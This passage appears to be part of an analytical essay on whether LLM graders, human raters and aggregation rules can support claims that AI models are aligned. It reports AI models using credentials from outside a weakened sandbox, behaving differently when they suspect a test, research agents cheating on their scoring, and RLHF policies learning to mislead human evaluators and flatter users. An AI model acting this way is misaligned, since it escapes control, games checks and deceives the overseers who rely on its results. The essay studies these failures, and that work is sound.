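The two correlated graders let through 12% of bad answers, three times as many as two independent graders would. If half of all answers are good and both graders pass every good one, an answer that passes one grader has an 83% chance of being good. Passing two independent graders raises this to 96%, but passing the two correlated graders raises it only to 89%.

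Adding graders may barely help. A correlation of 0.5 could arise because one bad answer in nine passes every grader, while each grader independently passes 10% of the rest. Going from two graders to three would then cut the share of bad answers that pass them all from 12% to 11.2%, and no number of graders could bring it below 11.1%. Training makes this worse because it moves the policy towards whatever passes. Zhou's policies learned to produce more wrong answers that all three judges accepted.

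A shared origin between grader and policy therefore usually weakens a claim of alignment, by an amount that depends on how correlated their errors are. If the grader cannot detect a fault at all, its verdict provides no evidence about that fault and the claim fails. For example, a judge that never recognises a certain kind of flattery is equally likely to report no flattery whether or not the policy flatters in that way.

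### Graders checked by graders

The regress objection is about the labels used to measure a grader's published accuracy. For factual questions, RewardBench 2 kept only items on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed about the correct answer. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the two models will sometimes agree on a wrong answer. A reward model that favored the correct answer on those items would lose points.

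Each link in a chain of graders adds uncertainty, which weakens the evidence but does not destroy it. Suppose grader A agrees with grader B on 90% of comparisons, and B agrees with people on 90%. A's agreement with people could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, and it would be 82% if the disagreements were unrelated. Adding another grader between B and people, with 90% agreement at each link, widens the range to 70% to 100% and lowers the figure for unrelated disagreements to about 76%.

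A claim that rests on models grading other models is unsupported if nobody has checked the last model in the chain on the kind of answer in question. This happened to Liu, Yu and colleagues, whose gold-standard judge approved refusals of harmless requests.

A chain of graders can also end in a known answer instead of another grader's opinion. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a test in which researchers trained unwanted behaviours into models and then had an auditing agent, itself an AI system, look for them. The agent found 7 of 10, and no further judge was necessary because the researchers knew what they had planted. With only ten cases, the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident. But the agent missed three behaviours that were there,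 so a clean audit doesn't prove that a model has no unwanted behaviours.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic based its headline claim about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one underlying model with different safeguards, on grades given by models. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that misaligned behaviour was low in its "automated alignment assessment" and similar to that of Opus 4.8. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the method used for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes how such an audit works. People write about 1,150 scenarios. An investigator model acts them out with the model under test in 2,300 sessions, writing the user's messages and the tool results. A separate judge model then scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions.

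People choose the situations, and models run the tests and grade the results. Even a separate judge may not be independent. If it is another Claude model, it probably applies some of the same standards as the tested model for what counts as honest or harmful.

Besides the audit, Anthropic uses reports from pilot use, automated monitoring of internal use and a review of training data in its alignment assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed adversarially, and the particular training that the models received. The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may find gaps in the reasoning, but it is weak evidence of whether Claude can be trusted.

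Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating still depends on the company's judgement, but the change shows that evidence from outside the automated audit can affect it.

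A later test relied less on a judge's opinion. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. It is easier to verify from records whether a model used a credential than whether an answer was sincere.

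The new scenarios were designed to tempt the model, so the 39% is consistent with the launch claim that Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour was low. It shows how much the result depends on which situations the audit covers. The fall to 3.1% is hard to interpret because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, even a perfect grader of its test behaviour can't show how it will behave in real use.

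The UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Some outside testing concerns automated AI research rather than alignment, including METR's work on Mythos 5.1 and the external testing cited in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Outsiders can also reach different conclusions from Anthropic's. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. He argues that this undermines Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for such acceleration, although the estimate was for a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close in ability.

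OpenAI's test of compliance with the Model Spec has the same weakness as Anthropic's audit, although people checked a sample of the grader's verdicts. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic ran its auditing agent on OpenAI's models as well as its own, so the grader and the OpenAI models it graded came from different developers. Anthropic found none of the models to be "egregiously misaligned", but it found concerning behaviour in all of them and was somewhat worried about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3. The results of Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues suggest that using a grader from a different developer reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them.

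### When Claude runs the alignment research

Models can also do the research that raises other models' scores. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in August by Anthropic and its collaborators, describes how agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods against ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. The agents worked on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tried to raise their scores on three to five public benchmarks for each fault. Fixed rules scored some of the benchmarks, and in others LLM judges graded free-form answers or whole conversations.

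The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the gaps closed on each benchmark, which penalizes uneven results. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting point scores zero. Methods that clearly reduced general ability were disqualified.

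The design is a fairly good answer to the charge that such grading is circular by definition. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per fault from the agents, and the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten faults. They then tested selected methods with Petri, a tool that conducts open-ended conversations to provoke bad behaviour, which they had not used for any selection. The trained models did better on almost every fault and conversation length. Improvements from optimising a single benchmark did not carry over in this way.

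Circularity is harder to rule out when the models share an origin. Claude proposed the methods, and a Claude monitor approved the code before each run. After the runs, another monitor looked for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. This process found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, while others copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. The 2.4% is a minimum because it includes only the cheating that Claude detected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that an agent that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

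The study compared Claude's methods with those of human researchers, but did not judge them by a human standard. It scored both on the same benchmarks, so the comparison could not reveal a fault in the benchmarks. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods, and Claude's best methods beat theirs on all seven faults they covered. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts.

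In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts reached an alignment score of 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is weaker evidence than the others, even though the model is far more important, because Petri was now the target of the optimisation rather than a held-out test. Sonnet 5, which has the same developer as Opus 4.8, had worked for 60 hours to raise the Petri score.

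### Is judging easier than answering?

Defenders of model grading reply that a judge can be reliable where a policy is not, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. When checking is easier, a grader can correct a policy even if both have the same abilities and training.

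Whether judging an answer is easier than writing one depends on the task. Liu and colleagues, who built the benchmark that ranks models by how well they judge other models' answers, cite research showing that verification is easier than generation for some tasks, and other research in which models wrote better answers than they could evaluate. Alignment includes both kinds of task. Checking whether an answer obeys a length limit is easier than writing a good answer within it, but checking whether an answer is honest may be harder than writing it, because the judge has to know what is true and perhaps also what the policy had reason to believe.

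AlignEval, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, relies on a different connection, the tendency of models that judge well to also answer well. They first used GPT-4o as the reference standard for both skills in 15 models. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with a baseline's, and its verdicts also served as the correct labels when the same models acted as judges. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the rankings by answering and by judging had a correlation of 0.97 when they excluded comparisons on which GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the answers, and 0.79 when they included them.

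So far, this shows only that models whose writing GPT-4o rates highly also agree with its judgments, which shared preferences could explain. Liu and colleagues therefore compared AlignEval's ranking of 23 models with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes. The correlation was 0.86 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.89 with labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Averaging AlignEval's ranks with those from IFEval, which uses simple programs instead of a judge to check whether models follow precise instructions, raised both figures to 0.95. But IFEval alone reached 0.92, so AlignEval added little.

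The choice of labels also changed individual models' rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first with Claude's labels and tenth with GPT-4o's. An earlier version of GPT-4o ranked second with GPT-4o's labels and tied for seventh with Claude's. Chatbot Arena's voters had ranked the two models third and fourth.

Calling the result a measure of alignment assumes that a model that recognises good answers will also give them. This is reasonable for "alignment" as Liu and colleagues use the term, which broadly means following instructions and giving helpful, high-quality answers. The assumption fails for faults such as sycophancy and deception, which are central concerns of a written specification. A sycophantic model may correctly pick the more candid of two reviews and still write the flattering one. A deceptive model would have no incentive to do badly on the test. Liu and colleagues also warn that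 a developer could raise a model's rank by training it as a judge, without improving its answers.

### Information the policy lacked

A grader can also do better than the policy because it has the correct solution, the results of running a program, or more time to reason. Reference solutions, for example, helped GPT-4 grade maths answers for MT-Bench. In such cases it matters less where the grader came from, because it and the policy are no longer working from the same evidence.

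*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes experiments where a judge reported faults and a system then tried to repair them. When the judge had not seen the material the system was supposed to respect, the repairs made the system worse on two of three collections of texts and made no clear difference on the third. Using a more capable judge did not make up for the missing material. Giving the judge the system's full evidence and requiring it to cite that evidence for each fault did help.

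Dietz's preferred method works on the same principle. Human experts list the facts that a good answer must contain, and an LLM checks whether each answer contains them, which she considers very reliable. The method guards against circularity only if people write the list. The rubrics in the stress test of the Model Spec would not have qualified, because Claude 4 Opus wrote them.

### Can a weak grader train a better policy?

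A policy can do more than copy its grader, so each generation of models need not inherit all the mistakes of the one before. Goel and colleagues tested this with small models as supervisors and larger ones as students. Each supervisor first learned a task from correct answers, then labelled new examples for the student to train on. Across 15 tasks and 12 pairs of models, the supervisors had an average accuracy of 79.2%, while the students improved from 75.1% before training to 82.5% after.

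The students avoided some of their supervisors' errors. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the student could have answered correctly had it been trained on correct labels, the student was right 72% of the time. Students also gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors had initially made different mistakes. This was partly because the gap in accuracy was also larger on those tasks, but a weaker relationship remained after adjusting for it.

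This is good evidence that models can improve by learning from imperfect graders. But the improvement also depended on outside input, because every supervisor had learned from correct answers before it labelled anything. The tasks also had known answers, so the researchers could tell that the students had improved. A developer who uses a model's verdicts to train for candour has neither advantage unless people have supplied some of the labels or check some of the results.

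Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would wait at least two weeks after finishing a model before using it to help train the next one, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*. The delay gives staff and outside testers a chance to find faults before the model can pass them on to the next one. It does little to expose a fault if the only graders checking for it have the same origin as the model.

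## Would human judgement be a better standard?

Graders can't be checked against other graders forever, and human judgement is the obvious final standard. To serve as that standard, human labels have to measure the quality of answers accurately and reflect preferences that a model ought to follow. Either requirement can fail, since raters may be careless or may carefully apply a bad standard.

### What raters overlook

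In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate chatbot answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked the same answers for ten kinds of error. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's material lowered it much less. Raters also agreed least about factual errors, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals.

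Tone affected which factual errors people noticed. Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. They also marked a sample of the answers themselves for comparison. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone the model was told to use | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
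| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers were testing for this effect, so their labels are not neutral, but the gap is large. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up and earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked. Their median pay was above £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

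A current LLM judge may do better than people here. Confident wording rarely misled Claude Opus 4.6 in the test by Yin and colleagues. The results are not directly comparable, because Claude chose between two answers, which is easier than finding an error in one. But they give no reason to assume that people are less biased graders.

Training can exploit people's weaknesses as it exploits an LLM judge's. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small policies on two tasks with known answers: answering a question about a long passage and arguing for the chosen answer, and writing a program. Paid evaluators, who earned bonuses for being right, then judged whether the output was correct.

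| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs people accepted, before and after training | People's overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Reading | reward model trained on human verdicts about such arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programming | passing the two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

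The policies hardly improved at the tasks themselves. Each reading question had two options, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time. Evaluators were wrong more often than that when they judged the policy trained with the second reward model. After training, the policy contradicted itself less often in its arguments and used invented evidence more convincingly. In programming, evaluators usually ran a few tests of their own. The trained policy wrote faulty programs that passed all of these tests, although it had never seen them, and its code was harder to read.

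Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens and ten minutes for a program. More time would probably have helped, because people working without a time limit had produced the correct answers to the reading questions. Human judgement therefore varies widely in quality, and developers can afford only the hurried kind in bulk. Rewarding correct answers directly improved the policy, which then misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong.

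### Items with more than one defensible label

Even careful raters can disagree when an item has no single right label. Guidelines for rating toxicity, for instance, may not specify whether quoting an insult counts. Researchers usually check a judge by having each rater pick one option, combining the picks into a single label, and counting how often the judge matches it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this method fails for items like these.

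Forcing raters to choose one label discards information about which labels they would accept. Suppose 30% of raters find one comment clearly toxic and 70% find it clearly harmless. Every rater thinks a second comment could reasonably go either way, and 30% happen to pick "toxic". Both comments get the same recorded votes. Yet a platform that removes comments when at least half of raters think they could reasonably be called toxic should keep the first and remove the second. A judge scored against the majority vote loses a point for calling the second comment toxic, even though every rater would accept that verdict.

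Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for every option they consider reasonable. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity on a public dataset of online comments. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. Someone must still set the cutoff, such as the "half of raters" in the example. They call this a policy decision, and collecting more labels would not settle it.

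Human results are also hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, prefers human experts to LLM judges for open-ended tasks, but concedes that another batch of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding new models to the benchmark becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Human labels cost far more than a judge's verdicts, so researchers often combine a few of the former with many of the latter. In prediction-powered inference, they use the human labels to estimate the judge's average error and then remove it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse this estimate:

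corrected score = judge's acceptance rate on unlabelled answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled answers

Suppose an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected answer scores 0. A judge accepts 90% of 10,000 answers, and people label a random 500 of them. People accept 82% of the sample, the judge accepts 10% of the sample that people reject, and people accept 2% of the sample that the judge rejects. Correcting the judge's average score for these disagreements gives 0.90 + 0.02 − 0.10 = 0.82.

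The 500 human labels alone would also have given 82%, so the judge contributes only precision. The variance of the corrected score, which measures how much it would change from one random sample to another, is:

variance of judge's verdicts / 9,500 + variance of (label − verdict) / 500

The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The differences between the judge's verdicts and the human labels have a variance of 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136, because the two disagree on 12% of answers and differ by 8 points on average. The variance of the combined estimate is about 0.000237. A single human label has a variance of 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476, so reaching the same precision without the judge would take about 625 human labels.

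The 95% margin of error shrinks from 3.4 points to 3.0. The uncorrected judge's large sample would have given a margin of only 0.6 points, but the judge's bias makes its estimate 8 points too high.

Dorner and colleagues also describe a tuned version that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts track the human labels poorly. In this example, the tuned version is worth about 690 human labels. Unlimited verdicts would raise that only to about 704, because the judge's error would still be estimated from only 500 human labels.

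*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of true and false acceptance into the estimate. In the example, the judge accepts 80 of every 82 answers that people accept (97.6%) and 10 of every 18 that they reject (55.6%). If s is the share that people would accept, then:

0.90 = 0.976 × s + 0.556 × (1 − s)

The solution is again 0.82. This equation works for new answers only if the two rates stay the same, but training against the judge changes them, as it did in Wang's experiments. Developers therefore need new human labels after training, whichever correction they use.

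Correcting an average also does not change individual verdicts. Subtracting 8 points from every score leaves the same answer with the highest score, so best-of-n selection and training would proceed as before. The correction cannot break ties either, and when Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each prompt, at least two tied for the top score on 99% of prompts.

### Why a judge can at most halve the labels

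How much a judge can save depends on the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. With ρ for that correlation, Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Their main theorem concerns a judge that agrees with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives a good answer. For such a judge, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the multiplier cannot exceed 2. A developer who needs 10,000 human labels without the judge still needs at least 5,000 with it.

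If a model gives good answers 90% of the time, a judge that accepted everything would also be right 90% of the time. The theorem therefore covers judges that are no more accurate than one that accepts everything. Such a judge can still be informative. Suppose that out of 100 answers, it rejects all 10 bad ones and 10 good ones. It is right about 90 of them. Every answer it accepts is good, so people would learn nothing from checking those, but an answer it rejects is equally likely to be good or bad.

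A coin toss has a variance of 0.25 and applies to a fifth of the answers, so the average variance after the judge's verdict is 0.05. Before the verdict it was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the multiplier is 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the same pattern gives 1.98, and the multiplier always stays below 2.

The proof assumes that each answer either passes or fails, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate is right on average. Comparing the judge's agreement rate to the model's score also makes most sense when judging is about as hard as answering. If judging is easier, the judge can save more labels. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could in principle save up to three quarters of them.

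Real savings are usually smaller than the limit. In the worked example, the judge agrees with people on 88% of answers, more than the model's 82%, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold. The limit there is 3, but the judge's actual multiplier is at most 1.4. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench with models from 2024 and earlier, the multiplier with pass-or-fail verdicts stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the multiplier somewhat.

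High agreement doesn't make uncorrected rankings reliable either. A judge that is right about 85% of answers could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further assumptions, only a gap of more than 30 points guarantees the right order, and leading models often differ by one or two points.

The result applies to any cheap substitute for the reference standard, and Dorner and colleagues mention poorly instructed crowdworkers as an example. If crowdworkers miss most of the factual errors that experts would find, their labels need the same correction as an LLM judge's, and a developer has to pay experts for it.

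### The case for preferences

Even with unlimited careful labels, developers would still need a reason to train a model on what people prefer. The usual defence is that preferences are the least presumptuous standard available, because a developer can follow people's choices without a theory of the good life. A developer that overrules those choices has to claim that it knows better than the people it serves, even though it has commercial interests of its own.

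The economist John Harsanyi defended a similar principle in 1977, preference autonomy, which holds that what is good for a person ultimately depends on what that person wants. Harsanyi meant what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, and he excluded malicious preferences such as sadism and envy.

This version can account for the experiments above, since someone who approved an answer because of an invented statistic would presumably withdraw that approval on learning the truth. But a recorded choice is then only evidence of what the person would want if better informed, which somebody has to estimate. A grader making that estimate needs better information than the rater had, and it also has to distinguish uninformed preferences from unusual ones.

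The defence is weaker for hired raters than for users. Hosking and colleagues told raters to imagine they had sent the prompt themselves and to say how happy they would be with the answer. Such a rating is a guess about someone else's preference, and respect for a user's autonomy gives little reason to follow a stranger's guess. Ratings from real users avoid this objection, but OpenAI believes such ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people in April 2025.

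### Norms for a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value. Words such as "cruel" and "tactful" both describe and judge an action, but a preference records only that one option ranks above another. Rational choice theory also requires preferences to be consistent without specifying which ones are acceptable.

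They also argue that some values have no common scale. Suppose a writer can't rank a blunt review of her novel against a gentle one. Fixing a small mistake in the blunt review improves it, but she still can't rank it above the gentle one. A reward model trained on her choices will still give each review a single score, but such scores can't represent her view. Different scores for the two original reviews would rank them, and equal scores would put the corrected review above the gentle one.

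Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet normative standards suited to its social role and negotiated by all stakeholders. Existing professions show why this is appealing. A tutor who writes a pupil's essay satisfies the pupil's preference but fails as a tutor. Likewise, an adviser can be right to give a candid assessment of a weak business plan even if most clients would prefer praise, because the adviser's job is to assess the plan.

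A defender of preferences can reply that the only way to discover what people would agree to is to ask them, which means collecting their preferences about rules. These can still differ from their preferences between answers. A person can endorse a rule that advisers should be candid and still enjoy being flattered, and comparisons between answers record only the enjoyment.

Role norms are also least settled for the role that matters most here, the general-purpose assistant, which is only a few years old. Medicine has had centuries to develop its standards. A grader would have to decide which role the model occupies in each conversation and what that role requires. With the parent who wanted a science curriculum without evolution, the model could be acting as an assistant, who carries out instructions, or as a teacher, who also has obligations to the children. The two judges that disagreed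 about the model's answer could both grade by role norms and still disagree.

### Whose votes, and by what rule?

People disagree, so using their judgement as the standard requires a way to combine their views. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to aggregate it. Standard reward-model training already commits developers to one aggregation method, an approximation of the Borda count.

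Social choice theorists call a voting rule independent of clones if adding a near-copy of a candidate doesn't change the result in any important way. The Borda count doesn't have this property. In the earlier example, where including the weak answer C made B win instead of A, C could have been a slightly worse copy of B. Language models often produce near-copies, so a developer could change the winner just by sampling two similar answers.

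Other rules for combining rankings also have faults. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no such rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions without making one voter a dictator. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which condition to give up. An explicit choice is at least open to public debate, unlike a rule that developers adopted without noticing.

The choice of raters matters too. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset (2024) from 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born or living in 75 countries. It links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. People differed in the subjects they raised and the models they preferred, and the ranking of models depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. The participants were online crowdworkers writing in English, so the real range of opinion is probably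 wider.

Even with a representative sample, someone has to decide which population it should represent. A company could poll its users, the citizens of its home country or everyone its model affects, and each poll could favour a different policy. People also rate only a tiny fraction of the answers a model will write. For the rest, a grader has to predict how the chosen population would have rated them, and any bias in its predictions becomes part of the result.

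Personalisation avoids a vote by letting each user set the standard for their own conversations. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on pairs of answers, one that met a particular user's stated needs and one written to ignore them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. But for meeting the user's needs, on a scale from 1 to 5, the answers that met them averaged about 4.9 and those written to ignore them about 1.5.

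The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. It had also written the answers, which may have helped it. The graders did not see the user's profile in this main test, so they judged by general quality and the needs most users share. Simply adding the profile made standard reward models less accurate, because they had not learned to use it.

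A grader that predicted each user's preferences perfectly would still need a rule for when to follow them. Some users want flattery, and some want help that would harm other people. Ma and colleagues don't address this problem, because their pairs concern needs that a model can meet without doing anything wrong.

### Public input to a constitution

Members of the public can also help write the principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. This constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's constitution,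 and performed about as well on tests of language and maths.

This process gives the text a claim to authority that a company's own document lacks, at least among the people it sampled. Participants could also consider a rule in general, without being distracted by a confident or flattering answer. But the process gives its organisers a lot of discretion. They removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and reworded statements for training. In Constitutional AI, merging two principles can change how much their subject influences the labels.

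Selecting statements with broad support also tends to leave out the disputes that most need settling. Nearly everyone can agree that a chatbot should be honest and should respect people's choices. A request for a curriculum without evolution sets those two principles against each other, and voting on each separately wouldn't settle which should take priority. The public could vote on that case too, but the grader would then have to decide which other requests are similar enough for the same answer to apply.
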